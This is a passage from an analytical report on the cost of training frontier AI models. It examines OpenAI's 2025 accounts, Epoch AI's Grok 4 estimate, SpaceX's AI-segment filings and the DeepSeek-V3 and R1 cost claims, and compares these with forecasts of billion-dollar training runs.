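In June 2026 Ed Zitron, a writer who is very critical of the AI industry's finances, published figures from OpenAI's audited statements, which the *Financial Times* verified. According to Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI's results were:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
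| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

OpenAI's expenses for 2025 were about $12 billion higher than it had seemed to expect, though most of the gap probably comes from accounting. Fortune (2026) called the total "staggering". Seven months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported from leaked documents that the company anticipated spending roughly $22 billion that year. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, puts OpenAI's 2025 losses at around $8 billion without non-cash expenses, which include pay in company shares and computing credits from Microsoft.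 That is about $13 billion less than the operating loss. The $22 billion projection went with an expected loss of $9 billion, so it looks like a cash figure, and it was close to what OpenAI spent in cash.

(The headline net loss of $38.5 billion has even less to do with training. It includes a large charge because OpenAI's rising valuation made its investors' convertible interests worth more.)

OpenAI can use credits for computing that Microsoft has paid for as part of its investment, so a cash budget can leave out some of the computing used for training. Late payment has a similar effect, and OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025.

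### How much of the research line was computing

The $19.18 billion research and development line also includes salaries, share awards and data, so it is too high for research compute. The accounts list OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft separately, which gives a better figure. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, and $10.59 billion of that was for research and development, equal to 55 per cent of the research line. Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training models.

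Greg Brockman's testimony supports this figure. He put compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, which according to Epoch AI was triple the amount for 2025. That implies about $16.7 billion for 2025, close to Microsoft's total charges. Either OpenAI bought little computing from other providers that year or Brockman's figures were very round, but a research bill far above $10.6 billion would be hard to reconcile with a total of that size.

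OpenAI's research spending in 2025 could have been lower than $10.6 billion. Sacra's profile of the company puts inference at $8.4 billion that year, and subtracting that from $16.7 billion leaves $8.3 billion for research. OpenAI had projected $9 billion, which falls between the two estimates.

An earlier leak is harder to reconcile with the other figures. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reported that OpenAI spent $3.76 billion on inference with Microsoft's cloud in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 figure is about twice the one in Epoch AI's breakdown and higher than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue. Microsoft's charges outside research and development came to $6.6 billion for all of 2025, less than the leaked inference figure for nine months.

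If both sets of documents are right and count the same thing, the research line included at least $2 billion of inference in 2025. This is quite possible, because reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data both involve running models. A cloud provider could reasonably label this work inference, even though it is part of the cost of developing a model. Alternatively, Microsoft's internal records and OpenAI's accounts may value the same computing differently, in which case the nine-month figure is weak evidence about the split.

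OpenAI's accounts for 2024 provide only a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate that research compute cost $5 billion. Research and development cost $7.81 billion in total, which leaves $2.8 billion for other research and development if that estimate is right. OpenAI had projected staff costs of $700 million, so the remainder would have to be mostly share awards and data. This seems plausible for a company whose engineers are among the highest paid in the world, but research compute could also have cost a billion dollars more or less than the estimate.

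### Projections against results

| Year | Projected research and training compute | Date of projection | Best evidence of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion, in Epoch AI's reading | September 2024 | No separate figure; whole research line $7.8 billion |
| 2025 | about $9 billion | During 2025 | $8.3 billion to $10.6 billion |
| 2026 | $15 billion | October 2024 | Probably over $30 billion |
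| 2026 | $32 billion | February 2026 | Probably close or somewhat low |

There are no accounts for 2026 yet, so the last two rows rely on partial evidence. Subtracting Sacra's $14.1 billion projection for inference costs from Brockman's $50 billion leaves about $36 billion for research. However, this compares one plan with another, not a plan with actual spending.

In the third quarter, OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, according to Dina. Its costs were therefore about $23.5 billion, more than two-thirds of what it spent in all of 2025. Microsoft's charges for research made up 31 per cent of OpenAI's total costs in 2025. If that share was the same in the third quarter, the charges would have been $7.3 billion, an annual rate of $29 billion.

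The increase in OpenAI's expected cash burn suggests a higher training cost. In February OpenAI expected $30 billion of revenue and $25 billion of burn in 2026, and by December it expected $35 billion and $45 billion. Revenue plus burn, a crude measure of spending, therefore rose from $55 billion to $80 billion. If training took the same share of the larger sum, it would cost $47 billion, but the extra money could equally have gone on inference for new customers or on advance payments for capacity that OpenAI will use later. Revenue rose by half between the second and third quarters, which makes spending on inference a more plausible explanation.

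OpenAI's projections were therefore good over a few months but poor over two years. The October 2024 plan for 2026 was probably too low by a factor of two or more. It implied that spending on research compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year from Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion, whereas reaching $32 billion in two years requires 2.5-fold growth a year.

OpenAI's total compute spending is growing about threefold a year, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The other figures fit this reasonably well. Spending rose 2.5-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.7 billion in 2025, and Brockman's $50 billion would be a further threefold rise. Epoch AI also reports that the power capacity of OpenAI's computing tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, from the equivalent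 of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million over the same two years, because newer chips do more work per watt.

### What these budgets imply for a single model

If OpenAI still used 9.6 per cent of its research compute for the final runs of released models, those runs would have cost about $1 billion in total in 2025 and would cost $3.1 billion in 2026. At MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent, the totals would be $2.4 billion and $7.2 billion. Each total covers all the models OpenAI releases that year, so any one released model is unlikely to have had a billion-dollar final run in 2025, especially since GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

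A billion-dollar run would take 3 per cent of OpenAI's $32 billion research compute budget in 2026. GPT-4.5 took about 8 per cent of research compute spending in 2024, on the middle estimate of its cost, and the same share in 2026 would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI has therefore quite probably been able to afford a billion-dollar model without spending an unusual share of its budget, although nobody outside the company has published evidence that it trained one.

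A $10 billion training run would have taken practically all of the research computing that OpenAI bought from Microsoft in 2025. In 2026 it would take 31 per cent of the planned training budget, about four times the share that GPT-4.5 took. OpenAI now spends so much that its accounts alone couldn't rule out a run of this size, whereas Anthropic's accounts nearly rule one out for the first nine months of the year. One reason to doubt that OpenAI did such a run is that it would have had to concentrate its computing on one model more than it apparently did in 2024.

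Subtracting the amounts for 2026 and 2027 from OpenAI's February forecast leaves about $343 billion for training from 2028 to 2030, or $114 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to final runs, OpenAI would spend $11 billion a year on them. If it raised and spent that money, and put most of one year's final-run budget into a single model, it would reach Amodei's $10 billion figure around the end of the decade, two or more years after he expected.

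## xAI's Grok models and the cost of a run on a known cluster

Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4, the most expensive model in Epoch AI's table, on Colossus, its own cluster in Memphis. Outsiders can follow the growth of xAI's sites there through satellite images and Musk's announcements. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, so it now has to report what its AI business spends. Outsiders can therefore compare a cost estimate for a Grok model with both the hardware and the reported spending. This is much harder for OpenAI or Anthropic because they rent most of their computing from others.

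### How Epoch AI priced Grok 4

Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, which the cost table rounds to $500 million. Epoch AI started from what xAI had disclosed about training Grok 3, the previous model, and applied an assumed scale-up factor to arrive at 246 million H100-hours.

Most of the scale-up was probably reinforcement learning. xAI spent as much compute on that stage as on pre-training, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025). If "as much" means equal chip-hours, each stage took about 123 million chip-hours and cost about $245 million. Grok 3 and Grok 4 had base models of the same size, so xAI may have built both on one pre-trained model. In that case, Grok 3 cost somewhat more than $245 million, and Grok 4 added roughly another $245 million. This is a loose inference, but if it holds, counting the shared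 base roughly doubles the cost of Grok 4.

Epoch AI then priced the chip-hours in two ways. At $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the cloud-rental cost is $467 million to $541 million. For the amortised cost, Epoch AI had to estimate the electricity. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 for the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips rarely draw their maximum. The result is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost $25 million to $62 million.

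The second method also gives a median of $490 million, so lost chip value must account for about $450 million of it, or $1.83 per chip-hour. That rate corresponds to a chip worth about $50,000, including its share of servers and network, under the formula of Cottier and colleagues.

Both methods use the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't show that this figure is correct. Epoch AI warns that it relies largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". The narrow range of rental prices reflects very little of that uncertainty.

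### What a different utilisation would do to the price

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which provides a check on the chip-hours. At the H100's usual peak speed, 246 million chip-hours would deliver 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The two estimates therefore imply a utilisation of 57 per cent, far above the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training.

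If the operation count is right, the run would have cost this much at lower rates of utilisation:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 175,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 per cent (implied) | 246 million | $490 million | 59 days |
| 40 per cent | 351 million | $700 million | 84 days |
| 28 per cent | 502 million | $1.0 billion | 119 days |
| 20 per cent | 702 million | $1.4 billion | 167 days |

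At an ordinary utilisation, then, Grok 4 would have cost about $1 billion. But 8-bit training may explain the 57 per cent. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers used for its usual peak speed. If xAI trained mostly in 8-bit, it needed only about 28 per cent of the higher peak, and the $490 million estimate holds. The estimate also holds if Epoch AI overestimated the operations but got the chip-hours right.

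The size of the cluster doesn't rule out any of the cases. The last column assumes 175,000 chips, based on $7 billion of hardware at Colossus in March 2025 and a price of $40,000 per chip. Grok 4 came out about four months later, in July. The first three cases fit into that time, and the fourth would fit if xAI had done the pre-training earlier.

The estimate could also be too high. If reinforcement learning took only half as many chip-hours as pre-training, the total would fall to about $370 million.

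### Models since Grok 4

Grok 4 no longer holds the record for training compute. On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data's chart of Epoch AI's database showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the most, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. Poleg's chart of record training costs ends in July, so it doesn't include Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

The Astra estimate is in operations, not dollars, and the conversion can put it on either side of a billion:

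| How to convert Astra's operations into dollars | Cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4's cost per operation, less 14 months of hardware improvement at 1.49 times a year | about $580 million |
| Grok 4's cost per operation | about $920 million |
| H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour | about $1.3 billion |
| The same, at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 | about $1.8 billion |

The first row is probably closest to how OpenAI trained the model, since it had large numbers of newer chips by 2026. Even so, Astra is the best candidate so far for a final run that cost a billion dollars.

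The direct dollar estimates for other recent models are lower. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges is $390 million for GPT-4.5, and Basu Ray estimates $500 million and $650 million for two Claude Opus models. None of these central estimates is above $1 billion for a single final run. However, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models, so a costlier run could easily be missing.

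In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In April 2026, he said that xAI was training seven models at once on Colossus 2, its newer cluster, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Grok 5 might be one of the seven, but he didn't say which.

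Doubling a model's parameters doubles the training compute if xAI uses the same amount of data, and quadruples it if xAI doubles the data too. Scaling Grok 4's $490 million cost accordingly gives $1 billion to $2 billion, and newer chips with twice the performance per dollar would halve that to between $500 million and $1 billion. The same calculation for the 10-trillion model gives $800 million to $2.7 billion. These ranges assume that reinforcement learning grows in proportion and that the models use the same fraction of their parameters for each word. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, so total parameter count is a poor guide to cost.

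The length of the project is also a poor guide to the cost of the run. SpaceX's prospectus described Grok 5 as already in training in May 2026, and the model was still unreleased in early December. But 凤凰网 reports that the company spent six to eight months rewriting its training software from scratch, and nobody outside the company knows how many months of the project the chips spent training the version that will be released.

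### What SpaceX's accounts add

SpaceX reports its AI business as a separate segment, which it has since renamed "Super Intelligence". The segment also contains the social network X, so its costs include advertising staff, payments to people who post, and severance for former Twitter employees. The figures up to March 2026 come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from The Primer Desk (2026), an anonymous research note based on the company's quarterly filings.

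| AI segment | Revenue | Operating costs | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $9.6 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $0.8 billion | $3.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $2.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $15.8 billion |

In the third quarter, revenue reached $7.56 billion and capital spending $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That brought capital spending for the first nine months of 2026 to about $40 billion, some 80 times the estimated cost of Grok 4. Much of that money paid for capacity that wasn't yet running.

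Research and development is the more useful expense line because SpaceX says it relates mainly to training Grok. It rose from $1.18 billion in 2024 to $5.06 billion in 2025, and was $2.38 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It covers cloud computing, power and chip depreciation, but also salaries and share awards.

The prospectus doesn't give research compute separately, but its explanations of the yearly changes narrow it down. Of the $3.89 billion increase in 2025, $1.67 billion was chip depreciation, $1.44 billion was cloud computing and infrastructure, and the other $775 million was staff and overheads. Adding the previous year's increase in depreciation to the first two amounts gives a minimum of $3.4 billion for research compute in 2025. Subtracting the $775 million from the whole line gives a maximum of $4.3 billion. This is close to the $4.1 billion leaked for Anthropic in the same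 year.

On those figures, Grok 4's final run equalled 11 to 14 per cent of a year's research compute, within the range of 10 to 23 per cent that Denain and Wu found for other developers. The match is partly luck, because some of Grok 4's training may have taken place in 2024 and xAI released other models in 2025.

SpaceX also measures cost differently from Epoch AI. If it writes off a $40,000 chip evenly over five years, the chip costs it 91 cents an hour, half of the $1.83 implied by Epoch AI's estimate. The same run would look much cheaper in SpaceX's books, and its share of research compute could be nearer 7 per cent.

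The accounts still rule out very large figures. Even if the computing was worth twice what SpaceX recorded, a $10 billion run in 2025 would have needed more than all of it. The accounts are less useful for choosing between $490 million and $1 billion for Grok 4. Research and development cost $908 million in the first quarter of 2025 and must have averaged about $1.4 billion in each of the other three quarters. A $1 billion run would have taken a large part of the first half's spending, so the lower figure is more likely, but the higher one is still possible because the accounting methods differ.

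### Renting Colossus to competitors

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, which made the link between xAI's hardware and its models much weaker. The deal runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes.

At the full rate, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, more than the roughly $9.5 billion SpaceX would spend on AI research and development in a year at its early 2026 pace. In the second quarter, one unnamed customer provided 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes this customer to be Anthropic. If so, the reduced fee for May and June saved Anthropic about $1 billion.

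At $1.25 billion a month, the full fee for the third quarter would have been $3.75 billion, half of the segment's revenue. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the segment's growth to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor, which makes coding software. Anthropic may also have been paying for more than the original deal. The monthly fee adds up to $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic's October prospectus listed up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX.

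The lease also indicates roughly what this computing is worth. 凤凰网 puts the number of chips in the agreement at about 325,000. If the monthly fee of $1.25 billion covers all of them, Anthropic pays about $5.27 per chip-hour. But many of the chips are newer than the H100, and by the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, one Nvidia GB200 processor does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If every chip were a GB200, the price would be about $2.10 per H100-hour equivalent, near the top of the range Epoch AI used for Grok 4. The real price is probably higher, since Colossus also contains older chips. SpaceX gives up this rent when it uses such chips for Grok, provided it could find another tenant.

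Google has since agreed to rent capacity too, for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Primer Desk. SpaceX says it has enough capacity for both its own models and its customers, and expects to sign similar contracts, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

Someone who tried to read the cost of Grok 5 from the size of Colossus 2 could therefore get almost any answer. Epoch AI estimated that the site had the capacity of 556,000 H100s in April 2026 and 1,112,000 in June. It listed Anthropic and Cursor as users alongside SpaceX's own AI division. A 90-day run at $2 per H100-equivalent hour would cost:

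| Part of Colossus 2 used for the run | Cost |
|---|---|
| The whole site as of June | $4.8 billion |
| The whole site as of April | $2.4 billion |
| Half of the site as of April | $1.2 billion |
| One-seventh of the site as of April | $340 million |

The last row assumes that the seven models Musk described shared the chips equally, but they surely didn't, because their sizes differed. The first row would be possible only if SpaceX turned away every tenant and stopped all its other training. Using the site's full construction cost, which Epoch AI put at $35.8 billion in August, would give a figure about a hundred times the one in the last row.

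Epoch AI can estimate how many chips a building holds from satellite images of its cooling equipment and power plants, but the images can't show whose model the chips are running. With 90 days' notice, a large block of chips could go back from Claude to Grok without any visible change at the site. Future accounts may help a little, because SpaceX will presumably charge the depreciation of rented chips to cost of revenue and keep only its own training under research and development. A rise in research and development expense would then be better evidence of a bigger Grok model than another building in Memphis would be.

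## DeepSeek-V3 and the claim that training had become cheap

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the number of chip-hours it used to train its V3 model, a figure that outsiders have to estimate for Grok 4. At rental prices, the run cost less than $6 million. GPT-4, trained more than two years earlier, had cost $78 million on the same measure. Many investors and journalists concluded that training had become cheap and that the forecasts of billion-dollar models were wrong.

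### How DeepSeek got to $5.6 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplies the chip-hours of each training stage by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
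| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips, so pre-training lasted just under two months.

This is the cloud-rental cost of a final training run. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid this rent. Buying 2,048 chips at $20,000 each, the price Amodei assumed for this generation, would cost about $41 million. DeepSeek wrote that the total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to find out how much it contributes.) The table also omits salaries and, presumably, the cost of the early R1-series model from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 during post-training.

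Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the chip-hours, but the count is easy to check roughly. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts of which only a few work on any given token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about four more:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

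Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that the cluster would have needed only 23 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed to complete the training run in the reported time. That is a low figure, and the article raises the question of why the run cost so much. The likely reason is that DeepSeek spread the model's experts over many chips, so nearly every token required sending data between chips over the H800's slow connections. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula to V3 and gets 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10 per cent below the reported number. These checks rely on DeepSeek's reported number of tokens, which nobody can confirm from the published model.

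V3 took far fewer chip-hours to train than some American models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train the biggest version of Llama 3.1. V3 performed at least as well with an eleventh of the chip-hours. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses. If the two companies trained on similar amounts of text, V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

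### The $294,000 model

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3 with a further stage of reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek gave no cost for this stage until September, when *Nature* published a version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that included one. The stage took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero, a first attempt that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, used 101,000 of those chip-hours. Producing examples for fine-tuning used 5,000, and R1 itself used 41,000.

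The $294,000 for R1 doesn't include the cost of training V3, the model R1 is built on, or the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips. Adding V3 brings the total for the final runs to $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave both amounts. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* instead set the $294,000 beside Sam Altman's remark that training a foundation model had cost OpenAI over $100 million. That comparison makes R1 look 340 times cheaper, but the ratio falls to about 17 when V3 is included.

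ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* said the paper appeared to have "completely shot down" Amodei's projection of models costing up to $100 billion. But Amodei was talking about the most expensive models anyone would build, and the $294,000 covered the last stage of training for a model that was already behind the best.

### What DeepSeek spent in total

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, attributed the wider sell-off in technology stocks to DeepSeek as well. The $5.6 million figure had already been public for a month. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and suspected that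 R1 got so much attention because it was the first model to show users its reasoning.

Four days later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek was much bigger than the headlines implied. They believed it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were presumably H20s, a slower model made for China. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which also used them for trading.

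Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the product. The comparison is fair, although DeepSeek had said what its figure covered. The $1.6 billion is the cost of buying machines that will serve several purposes over several years, so it isn't the cost of V3 either. V3's chip-hours equal 0.6 per cent of what 50,000 chips can supply in a year, or 1.6 per cent counting only the H100s and H800s.

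Other companies' spending gives a better estimate of the development cost. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of their research compute on final training runs. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 implies that it spent $26 million to $61 million on research compute. It also had to pay about 150 employees, and it had enough chips that it could have spent much more on compute. The two models probably cost at least several times the published figure to develop.

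Some of SemiAnalysis's suspicions look weaker now. Patel and colleagues thought the first R1 paper left out the amount of computing used because it would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people believed. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for about twelve days. Epoch AI's estimate of around $1 million was also too high, mainly because it didn't know how many answers the model generated at each step of training.

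### Amodei's reply

Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument but denied that it was a surprise. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote in late January 2025, so an equally good model should have been three or four times cheaper to train by then. He guessed that V3 was behind Sonnet by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of V3's quality needs half the computation. Together, the trend and the lower quality would make V3 about eight times cheaper than Sonnet, and he judged it "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

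Whether that is right depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which Amodei did not disclose. If "few $10M's" means $30 million to $90 million, V3 was 5 to 16 times cheaper, and the eightfold saving he expected is near the middle of that range. V3 was behind the trend only if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million. Since Amodei knows the cost, his claim suggests that it was below that figure, provided he was counting costs the way DeepSeek does.

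The other inputs are guesses. In 2020, Amodei's team had measured a rate of only 1.68-fold a year, without counting better hardware or more efficient use of it. At that rate, V3 should have cost about a third as much as Sonnet, but it cost much less than that. The fourfold rate has some outside support, as Patel and colleagues cite estimates of the same size for algorithms alone. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed American developers in software efficiency by around six months.

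I find the general point more convincing than the exact factor of eight: V3 was a strong result from a

 company close behind the leaders, and somebody was due to produce one at around that time.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability can fall every year while the cost of the most advanced model rises. Suppose that the best model of some year costs $100 million, that the cost of matching any given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and that spending on the most expensive run grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI's dashboard has it. After *t* years:

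cost of matching the old model = $100 million ÷ 4ᵗ

cost of the most advanced model = $100 million × 3.5ᵗ

| Year | Matching the original model | Most advanced model | The same advanced model with the original methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $350 million | $1.4 billion |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $1.2 billion | $19.6 billion |

In year 2, one company announces that it has matched a famous $100 million model for $6 million, while another spends $1.2 billion on a single training run. Both are following the same trends. The second company spends that much because it gets a model that would have cost almost $20 billion two years earlier, as the last column shows.

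Developers could keep their budgets flat and still get a better model each year, or spend less and get an equally good one. Amodei expected them to reinvest the whole saving, and he predicted that American companies would apply DeepSeek's methods to models costing billions of dollars. The investors who sold Nvidia's shares were in effect betting that developers would need fewer chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending has kept growing about fourfold a year, which fits Amodei's prediction much better.

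### Falling prices for using a model

The best recent measurements of falling cost concern running models rather than training them. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, found that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (Thompson 2025), put the fall at five- to tenfold a year and noted that much of the progress on benchmarks had come from using costlier models.

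Dividing a training cost by 13 each year would be a mistake, because a price includes the seller's profit. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold two years later, possibly because the first company to reach that level can charge a premium for a while. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $60, and Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin.

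A developer can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. DeepSeek fine-tuned a series of small models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples that came largely from its reasoning models. The small models were cheap to make and run, but only because DeepSeek had already paid for the large ones.

### Later Chinese models

Cost figures for later Chinese models cover different parts of the work, and the smallest tend to cover the least:

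| Model | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | $5.6 million | The final run |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | $294,000 | The reasoning stage, on top of V3 |
| MiniMax-M1, 2025 | $530,000 | The reinforcement learning stage |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | $15 million to $45 million | The final run; a rough calculation, explained below |
| GLM-5, 2026 | $200 million to $300 million | Unclear; an anonymous and contested estimate |

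The MiniMax figure, from a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), covers 512 H800s for three weeks. Before those three weeks, MiniMax had continued pre-training an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. At V3's rate of chip-hours per token, adjusted for MiniMax-M1's 46 billion active parameters, that pre-training would have cost about $3.4 million, six times the published amount.

*一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, notes that Moonshot didn't disclose how many chips or tokens it used for the main pre-training of its Kimi K3 model. But K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, 2.8 times as many as V3. If Moonshot trained it on one to three times as much text as V3, at V3's cost per operation, the run cost $15 million to $45 million. The article supposes that Moonshot had several thousand Hopper-class chips. Using 3,000 to 10,000 of them for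 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost $13 million to $43 million, so the estimate is at least feasible.

K3 is also an example of a Chinese developer using efficiency gains to train a bigger model. 华尔街见闻 credits Moonshot with a nearly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency, and K3 has 2.78 trillion total parameters, about four times as many as V3. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3.

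The GLM-5 estimate deserves little weight. If it covers only the final run, and its developer Z.ai still spent 12.3 per cent of its research compute on final runs, then that research compute would have cost between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion. Anthropic's leaked figure for 2025 was $4.1 billion, and Z.ai is a far smaller company. If the estimate is right at all, it more plausibly covers the whole development effort.

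Markets reacted to K3 much as they had to R1, although K3's developer, unlike DeepSeek, had not published its training chip-hours. An index of chip stocks fell 12.5 per cent in a week in July 2026, and 钛媒体's *Kimi K3，让谁紧张？* attributed the start of the fall partly to the model's release.

American companies train cheap models too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, as taking 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than V3 cost. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, when the company spent somewhere between $8 billion and $11 billion on research compute.

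### Which projections the case contradicts

V3 most undermines claims about how much it costs to enter the field. Larry Ellison had said a few months earlier that competing with a "real frontier model" would take around $100 billion over four or five years. Even on SemiAnalysis's estimate, DeepSeek's servers and their operation cost about $2.5 billion, a fortieth of that, and DeepSeek used them to train a model that Amodei placed seven to ten months behind the American ones. Customers might not care about that gap, though Ellison could reply that a model that far behind isn't at the frontier.

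V3's low cost does not contradict the projection by Cottier and colleagues, which concerns only the most expensive publicly announced model. Seven months after V3, xAI released Grok 4, whose final training run cost almost 90 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 300 times V3's training compute. Amodei's dates for a $10 billion model were too early, but not because of V3, since he had already accounted for falling costs in his later forecasts.

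V3 could still undermine those forecasts indirectly, by making expensive models a worse investment. If a competitor can match a new model within a year for a small fraction of the cost, the company that paid for the original has less than a year to earn its money back, and investors may be unwilling to fund a $10 billion training run. This risk had not stopped the spending by late 2026. In February 2026, thirteen months after Nvidia's shares crashed, OpenAI was planning to spend $32 billion on training that year, more than twice what it had planned before V3 came out.

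## Forecasts of hundred-billion-dollar clusters

The largest forecasts of 2024 and 2025 were about the cost of computing clusters rather than of single training runs. They included Amodei's remark about $100 billion clusters by 2027 and forecasts from Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI and its partners, and the AI 2027 scenario. Outsiders can check these forecasts against satellite images and building permits.

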